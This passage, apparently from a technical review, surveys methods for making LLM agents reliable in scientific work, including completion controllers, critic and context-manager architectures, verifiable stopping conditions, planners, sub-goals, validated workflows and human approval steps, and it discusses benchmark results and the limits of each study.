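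The main controller was Jev 1.13, a small model built to choose among fixed options and give a probability for each. Vats compared it with no controller, simple rules, Claude Haiku 5.5, and a placebo that chose at random, picking each option about as often as Jev had in earlier runs. Each version attempted each of the 21 tasks three times.

| Controller | Tasks passed | Cost per attempt | Requests to verify per attempt |
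|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | $0.177 | – |
| Rules | 73.0% | $0.191 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.2% | $0.213 | 1.30 |
| Jev 1.13 | 73.0% | $0.206 | 0.51 |
| Placebo | 71.4% | $0.156 | 0.33 |

Jev raised the cost by 19%, averaged over the per-task cost ratios, and left the pass rate unchanged. With 21 tasks, the study could have missed a change in pass rate of about ten percentage points in either direction. The evidence for the added cost is clearer, since cost rose in 15 of the 21 tasks.

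When Vats gave Jev the 53 requests to finish from the runs without a controller, Jev ranked successful runs above failed ones with an AUROC of 0.78. However, its estimated probability that a run was complete averaged only 50%, although 46 of the 53 runs had passed. It would have accepted 24 requests, 23 of them correctly, and required verification for the other 29, only six of which involved a real error.

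Even a perfect check before stopping could have helped in at most seven of the 63 attempts without a controller, or 11%. Seventeen of those attempts failed, but ten ran into a time or cost limit and never asked to finish. In the other seven, the agent finished with a wrong result, and it would still have had to find and repair the error.

Jev could have saved money by abandoning hopeless runs, but no controller ever did so. All 15 attempts at a task involving the video game Doom continued until they reached a limit. Verification explains only part of Jev's extra cost. More than half arose before the first request to verify or in runs without one, probably because Jev's other advice made runs longer.

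Checks help only when errors are common enough, which explains much of the difference from Liu's results. Liu started half of the runs from unfinished work, whereas Sonnet 5.5's requests to finish were usually correct. ECT also tests recorded evidence, while Jev's advice only prompts the same agent to look again.

### DeReAct

*DeReAct* (Vohra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent's work among three language models. The "Brain" reasons about the task and proposes the next command. The "Critic" checks the command for errors such as invalid syntax and can block it. After each command that runs, the "Context Manager" rewrites a summary of what the tool results support, leaving out the Brain's unverified reasoning. The run can end successfully only when the Context Manager decides that this summary supports completion.

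For GAIA, the benchmark of general research questions, the summary includes a grade for each finding, based on how directly the agent obtained it, and a list of unresolved concerns: assumptions, unverified facts, alternative answers and doubts about sources. The Context Manager must keep this list until direct evidence settles every point. In the chemist's case, "ethane may not have converged" would stay on the list even if the Brain had moved on to the next molecule. But the Context Manager is itself a language model, so it could still drop the point by mistake.

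Vohra and colleagues ran every task three times on GAIA and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The costs assume no prompt caching.

| Benchmark and Brain | Success, ReAct → DeReAct | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 34.9% → 41.4% | $0.02 → $3.67 |
| GAIA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3% → 54.5% | $0.57 → $5.08 |
| GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.6% → 62.6% | $1.70 → $4.85 |
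| SWE-bench, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 37.0% → 44.0% | $0.32 → $2.79 |
| SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9% → 54.1% | $3.55 → $5.38 |
| SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.9% → 65.6% | $3.94 → $3.94 |

The weaker models gained most, although Sonnet's gain on GAIA isn't statistically significant. A few very long runs, of up to 1,000 steps, account for much of the cost. Even so, Opus 4.5, a stronger model, scored 20 points higher on GAIA without the extra parts than Qwen3-Coder did with them, at less than half the mean cost.

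For Opus, the benefit was better evidence. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged the evidence complete in 70% of the agent's GAIA runs with DeReAct and 61% without. It also found that answers the agent admitted were guesses fell from 21% to 15%. That may matter more in science than a percentage point of accuracy, because a chemist has no reason to trust a guess, even if it happens to be right.

A weak reviewer can make a strong agent worse. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 served as Context Manager for Opus on GAIA, success was 5 points lower than with plain ReAct. A high rejection rate doesn't show that a reviewer is good. Haiku rejected about 93% of Qwen's final answers on both GAIA and SWE-bench. Without the Critic, these rejections raised success by 4.9 points on GAIA but lowered it by 3.5 points on SWE-bench.

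No experiment isolates the effect of the list of unresolved concerns. The closest one, on SWE-bench, instructed the Context Manager to keep the requirements and open issues in view and to accept an answer only after seeing passing tests. With Haiku as the reviewer, this changed the effect of DeReAct on Opus from −4.7 to −1.8 points, but the test requirement may have mattered more than the list. Reviewers also made better judgments where tests existed. For the Opus configurations in the table, Opus 4.7 rated the handling of final answers as poor in 16% of sampled GAIA runs and 3% of SWE-bench runs.

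### Which scientific steps have a checkable end

Some scientific steps can be tested the way software is, but someone has to state the condition for passing. Frochte and Schmidt (2026), in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, had agents build simulation models of mechanical and electrical devices from measured data. A model passed if its error was at most √2 times the measurement noise. The agents knew the noise level but not this limit. Of 53 failed runs on simulated devices, 40 ended with a model whose error exceeded the limit even on the data used to fit it. In 23 of those 40, the agent's report mentioned the deviation or a weakness in the model.

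Frochte and Schmidt then repeated three combinations of model and task that had mostly failed in this way. When the task stated the limit, 13 of 24 runs succeeded, compared with none of nine without it. The effect would probably be smaller in easier cases, but adding one sentence to a task takes almost no effort.

A model can also fit the data well and still be physically impossible. One agent's model of an electric drive matched the data almost to the noise level, including five experiments the agent had never seen. But over 20 seconds, the simulated motor took in 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy. Comparing power in with power out exposed the error immediately. More measurements of the same kind would not have helped, because the faulty model predicted the same current and speed as a correct one.

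Several common steps have end conditions of this kind:

| Step | What a program can test | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry optimisation | The largest force is below a stated limit, and no vibrational frequency is imaginary. | Whether the method suits the molecule |
| Chemical reaction | The mass of each element is the same before and after, within the measurement error. | Whether the agent identified the products correctly |
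| Laboratory assay | The positive control gives a signal and the negative control doesn't. | Whether the sample represents what the scientist wants to study |
| Instrument calibration | The instrument reads known standards within a tolerance. | Whether it is accurate outside the tested range |
| Fitting a model | The error is near the noise level, and energy is conserved. | Which of several models that fit is right |

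Scientific software already provides some of these tests. ASE, a widely used Python library for atomic simulations, has optimisers that test the force on every atom, according to *Structure optimization* in its documentation. The source code on the Technical University of Denmark's website shows that each run returns whether the forces have converged, so a gate can read the result directly.

Other decisions have no such condition. No general test can establish whether an agent has asked a useful question, considered enough alternative explanations or read enough of the literature. Nor is there a general test for whether an unexpected signal is a discovery or contamination, although a further experiment may settle it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) ranks the available checks by how trustworthy they are. Formal proof checkers come first, then executable tests, then simulators and physical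 measurements, and finally a model's own judgment. Few fields outside mathematics have anything as reliable as a proof checker.

Even highly automated systems leave some of these judgments to people. *LatticeMind* (2026), a system for quantum-mechanical calculations of materials, uses programmed gates between workflow stages but relies on experts to assess whether the physical model is adequate. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) proposes a similar division for research in general, in which people supply the starting assumptions and review any new assumptions and the conclusions, while software verifies the work in between.

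## Fixing the order of steps in advance

Besides using gates to check work the agent has already done, a designer can fix some or all of the steps before the run, so that the model doesn't choose them. This suits the chemist's procedure well, because its five steps come in the same order for every reaction. If a program runs the steps, the model can't skip the convergence check, but the program can't do anything its author didn't foresee.

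Designs differ in how much they take from the model:

| Design | What sets the order, and when | What happens when a step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Planner above a ReAct executor | A model, one step at a time during the run | The planner reads the result and picks another next step. |
| Tracked sub-goals | A model, once before the first action | The agent tries another action, but the list of sub-goals stays the same. |
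| Validated workflow | People, before anyone makes a request | The user changes a value and runs the workflow again. |
| Fixed pipeline | A program, from a form that the model fills in | A monitor reports the problem. |

### A planner above the agent

Molinari and Ciravegna (2026), in *Reason-Plan-ReAct*, divide the work of a ReAct agent between a planner and an executor:

1. The planner writes one sub-question, such as a request to calculate an average.
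2. The executor answers it in a ReAct loop of its own and returns the result.
3. The planner reads the result. If it is what the planner expected, the planner writes the next sub-question. Otherwise it looks for the likely cause and writes a corrective step or tries another route.

The planner's history stays short because it excludes the executor's failed calls. The executor's history also stays short, because it includes only the first 100 tokens of a long tool output. The rest goes into a variable that the executor can analyse with Python.

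The test used ToolQA, a set of questions about databases and documents, and four open models with 14 to 120 billion parameters. Across five sets of easy questions, plain ReAct averaged 47% accuracy and the planner version 46%. On the hard sets, they averaged 19% and 21%. Most of the planner's advantage came from one hard set, where accuracy rose from 8% to 27%, while plain ReAct did better on two others. On easy questions, the planner often added useless steps, such as loading the same database again.

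The plain agent could take only 20 steps, whereas the pair could take up to 100. To test whether this explained the difference, Molinari and Ciravegna gave the plain agent 100 steps on the questions where it had run out of steps and the planner version had succeeded. With gpt-oss-20b, the only model they tested this way, accuracy rose by only 4.8% on average. They conclude that more steps don't help an agent that has taken a wrong path.

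The published accuracies support a weaker conclusion. Averaged over all ten sets, gpt-oss-20b scored about 9% with a 20-step limit, 13% with a 100-step limit and 24% with the planner. Raising the limit therefore closed more than a quarter of the gap. It might have closed more, because the researchers didn't rerun the questions that both versions had failed. The rule for long outputs may account for another part of the gap, since the plain agent appears not to have had it.

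### Sub-goals that the agent has to name

In *SGG-ReflAct* (Jung and Jung, 2026), a model divides the task into four sub-goals before the run, and this list stays fixed. On every turn, the agent names the sub-goal it is working on, describes its progress in one sentence, and then acts. The agent still chooses every action, but if the list lacks a necessary step, the method has no way to add it later.

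They tested this on ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory in text form with tasks such as boiling a substance or mixing paints. One comparison was plain ReAct, and another was an agent that compared its progress only with the final goal:

| Tasks solved | ReAct | Compares with the final goal | Compares with the active sub-goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.2% | 55.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.8% | 40.3% | 45.0% |
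| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.5% | 25.6% | 33.6% |

All three models date from 2024, and each attempted the 211 episodes once, so a gain of eight points is about 17 episodes.

A plan alone made little difference. Adding the sub-goals to Llama's prompt raised its success by 1.9 points, and making the agent name the active sub-goal added another 6.1. This fits Jha and colleagues' earlier finding that agents often abandon the plans they state.

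The method helped most where the order of actions matters. Llama's success on boiling tasks rose from 0% to 55.6%. On questions about lifespans, which need only two actions, its success fell from 66.7% to 53.3%, probably because the planner still produced four sub-goals.

Many bad plans only restated the task. One plan for melting a substance contained the sub-goal "change its state to liquid", which doesn't mention a source of heat. A chemist's planner could make the same mistake by writing "obtain the optimal geometry" instead of "run the optimiser until `converged` is true". When Jung and Jung told the planner to name the necessary operations, GPT-4o's success rate on tasks that involve a change of state rose by up to 16.7 percentage points, although Llama's fell by 5.6. They also let a model search among alternative plans, with up to 42 calls per task. The resulting plans were less successful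 than the plan from a single call in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, since a search can't find a good plan if none of the candidates contains the necessary operation.

### Workflows that must validate as a whole

*Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, March 2026) proposed schema-gated orchestration, in which people write the workflows beforehand. A registry stores each workflow with the type of every input and output. When a scientist describes a goal, the model searches the registry for a suitable workflow and fills in its fields from the conversation. Software then checks the complete workflow, and no step runs until all of it passes.

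This can catch errors that checking each call separately would miss. Strickland and colleagues give the example of a workflow that loads a dataset, trains a model on some of its columns and uses that model to design new materials. Each call can be valid even if the dataset lacks those columns or the model predicts different properties from the ones the last step needs. For the reaction energy, a workflow could use a single `method` field for all three energy calculations, so that the agent couldn't mix B3LYP and PBE energies.

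If a value is missing or has the wrong type, the system asks the user for it. If a result is unexpected, the user can ask for a change, such as a different way of validating the trained model. The system checks the workflow again and reruns it with only that value changed, which makes the two runs easy to compare. But a check before the run can't show that the ethane optimisation will return `converged: false`, so the workflow's author has to foresee this and include a test between the steps.

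Strickland and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The system can do only what its registry contains, and the registry is likely to have the most gaps in new areas of research. Answering questions before every run slows exploration. A valid workflow may still be scientifically unsuitable because the system, like Liu's completion certificates, enforces only the conditions somebody wrote down. Strickland and colleagues have not yet measured how the design works in practice.

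The proposal grew out of interviews with 18 experts from nine companies and one independent consultancy, in industries such as food, packaging and specialty chemicals. The experts wanted any calculation that enters the scientific record to be repeatable, and they wanted to try alternatives quickly without rebuilding a pipeline. One materials scientist said that roughly three quarters of formulation work combines known components with small variations, which a stored workflow handles well.

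The interviews are better evidence of what such users want than of how many want it. All the participants came from the customer network of Intellegens, a machine-learning company with which eight of the ten researchers are affiliated. The sample therefore probably contains too many companies that already use such software. The counts of how often each topic came up are from keyword searches, which sometimes matched the wrong meaning. For example, "a reason to believe" counted as a remark about explaining an AI system's reasoning.

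### Can a model write the workflow?

A registry would grow faster if a model could write the workflows. In *From Prompt to Pipeline*, Alam and Roy (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 could do this for ten standard bioinformatics analyses. Five were for Galaxy, where users assemble a workflow in a browser, and five were for Nextflow, where they write it as a script.

In this study's Galaxy results, all three models described a workflow that correctly identified, at the first attempt, which exon (a segment of a gene) on chromosome 22 has the most single-letter variants. Balis, Orzechowski and colleagues (2026) understate these results in *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* when they cite the study as showing that the workflows looked right but that none ran without manual correction.

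However, the models supplied only instructions, and the researchers built each Galaxy workflow by hand. For Nextflow, the prompts asked for an outline of the modules. The study therefore tests whether a model can plan an analysis for a person to build, which is easier than producing a workflow that runs by itself.

In one analysis, a file labelled the chromosomes "1" or "20", while the gene database used labels such as "chr1" and "chrX". GPT-4o left out the step to convert them, so the workflow couldn't match the file's regions to genes correctly. It added the step only after a second prompt described the mismatch and asked for the labels to be made compatible. For a workflow to annotate a bacterial genome, GPT-4o named tools that the researchers couldn't find in Galaxy, and after a second prompt it gave another workflow they couldn't build.

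Models are also much better at using some workflow systems than others. *Do Large Language Models Speak Scientific Workflows?* (Yildiz and Peterka, 2025) tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 on writing configuration files for systems that run on supercomputers. The files were scored from 0 to 100 on similarity to a reference file, and averaged 60 for the widely used ADIOS2 and 25 for the less common Henson. When asked to add Henson commands to a program, o3 and Gemini used functions that don't exist. The researchers didn't run the output, so a file that worked but differed from the reference would also have scored badly.

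These results are too old to show what current models can do. Balis and colleagues tested the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but only on filling in a form, so their study doesn't show this either. An agent that can run its own workflow would probably notice a missing tool, but mismatched labels may produce too few matches without causing an error.

### A pipeline in which the model only reads the request

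Balis and colleagues avoid the problem by not letting the model write the workflow at all. Their system analyses data from the 1000 Genomes Project, a public catalogue of human genetic variation:

1. The model turns a request into a form that lists the populations, chromosomes and regions to study. If the request is ambiguous, the system asks for clarification.
2. The scientist approves or corrects the plan.
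3. Software prepares the computers, downloads the data and measures its size.
4. A program builds the workflow from the form and these measurements.
5. The scientist approves the run.

The same form and measurements always produce the same workflow. The program can still respond to the data in ways its author planned for. For two small genes, the first estimate was 66 parallel jobs, but the measurements showed that one was enough.

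Experts write plain-text documents to help the model. One translates "European" into the project's code EUR, and another gives the positions of genes. Claude Opus 4.6 filled in every field correctly for 44% of 150 requests without the documents and 83% with them. GPT-5.4 improved from 39% to 80%. With the documents, both models were always right when a request used official codes or common names. When they had to infer the genes from a disease, Claude was right in 87% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 63%. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the test requests, which a genomics specialist checked.

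At 83% accuracy, the form is wrong for about one request in six. The program can then correctly build a workflow for the wrong question, and the scientist's approval is the only safeguard.

Three complete runs with Gemini 2.0 Flash took between 10 minutes and nearly two and a half hours. The model accounted for less than a tenth of a cent of each run's cost. A monitoring agent is designed to report stalled tasks and repeated failures, but all 220 computing tasks succeeded, so the runs didn't test what happens after a failure. Using these reports to improve later plans is left for future work. Every new field also needs its own documents and program.

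### Reproducible runs without a fixed order

The main benefit of a fixed order is that others can repeat the analysis. *R-LAM* (Sureshkumar, 2026) is designed to keep this benefit while letting the model choose each step. The model submits every action as a structured object with its inputs, parameters, preconditions and expected effects. A program validates the action, runs it and records the result together with the software environment. If the action fails, the program stores the error and any partial output. The model then proposes a recovery, which is linked to the failure in the record.

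A scientist can later replay a run, or branch from one step with a changed parameter without recomputing the earlier steps. For example, the chemist could try another energy method without optimising the three geometries again.

The evidence for R-LAM is thin. A fixed script, an unconstrained agent and an agent under R-LAM each trained the same simple classifier on a breast cancer dataset in five steps. All three reached the same accuracy, and of the two agents, only the one under R-LAM left a record of its actions. The task gave the agents no reason to change the usual order. Replay returns the same numbers because it reuses the stored outputs, so it documents what the agent did but doesn't show that a new calculation would give the same result.

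### When the order has to change

In research, a result often changes what the next step should be. If the negative control in an assay gives a signal, the scientist should look for contamination before testing another sample. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes biomedical research as a loop in which each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. In this loop, the AI system would keep reviewing its hypotheses as results arrive, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. A program could fix the order of steps within each experiment, but not the order of the experiments, because that depends on the results.

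Whether a fixed order is worthwhile depends on how often the plan has to change. Suppose a workflow succeeds in 98% of the cases it suits and fails in all others, while an agent that chooses its own steps succeeds in 75% of all cases. The workflow does better if it suits more than 0.75 / 0.98 = 77% of cases. A system that uses the workflow for familiar requests and the agent for the rest could do better than either alone. It would have to recognise unfamiliar requests, which may be the hardest part for a model that already has a workflow available.

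A fixed workflow also repeats its mistakes. If its author entered the force threshold in the wrong unit, every run for every molecule will have the same error. An agent that makes this mistake independently in 20% of runs will make it three times in a row in only 0.8% of cases, so repeating the calculation would usually expose it. Repeating the workflow gives the same wrong answer each time, which looks like confirmation. But once somebody finds the error, correcting it once fixes all future runs, and a good record shows which earlier results to recompute.

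Another objection is that stronger models may need less structure, but the evidence is mixed. On household tasks, sub-goals raised Llama's success by 14.9 points over the agent that looked only at the final goal, but GPT-4o's by 0.7, perhaps because GPT-4o already solved nearly 90% of the tasks. In the simulated laboratory, where both had room to improve, the gains were 8.0 and 8.5 points. In the single-cell study, an agent that chose its own steps had the best total score, and Ríos-García and colleagues measured only a small effect of the scaffold. Neither study isolated the effect of step order. None of the tests of planners and sub-goals used a frontier model from 2026, so we can't tell from them whether such models still benefit.

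Even a very capable agent may need some steps fixed in advance. For example, a laboratory can reasonably require a person's approval before an agent uses up the last of a sample.

### What scientists want to decide themselves

In November 2026 the research institute Ai2 published *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which reports on interviews with 17 scientists from the natural, applied and social sciences. Many of them would gladly hand over time-consuming work, such as processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and routine administration, but they wanted to be able to verify how the agent had done it. A correct final answer doesn't show which papers the agent left out, whether it followed the requested method or which files it opened.

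The interviews also suggest that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on and how they carry them out. Some of the scientists' concerns are easy to turn into fixed rules. A program can enforce a temperature limit in a laboratory protocol or block access to confidential files, whatever order the agent works in. Other concerns have little to do with reliability. One early-career biologist deliberately limited the use of AI while learning skills to pass on to future students, and another researcher asked whether a correct result is enough if the researcher has learned nothing.

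EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that the study's 17 participants drew no single boundary that applied to every task. This is an argument against giving every laboratory the same fixed order, since researchers may want to approve different steps. The participants can't represent scientists in general, because they were few, all worked in the United States, and came from a network that Ai2 had built through an earlier survey.

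A written plan can help people review an agent's work even if it doesn't improve the agent's success rate. In *From Overload to Insights* (2026), which studied an agent for analysing complex scientific data, participants found the agent's reasoning easier to check when it wrote out an implementation plan. They were willing to rely on the agent if it also cited its sources, explained what it was doing and let them intervene.

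An approval step protects a run only if the scientist reads the plan, and in everyday use scientists question only some of what they get. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. They did so more often when the request required more expertise, even within the same kind of task. Messages don't show what people check outside the chat, so the true share may be higher. An agent that asks for approval at every step may make careful reading less likely.
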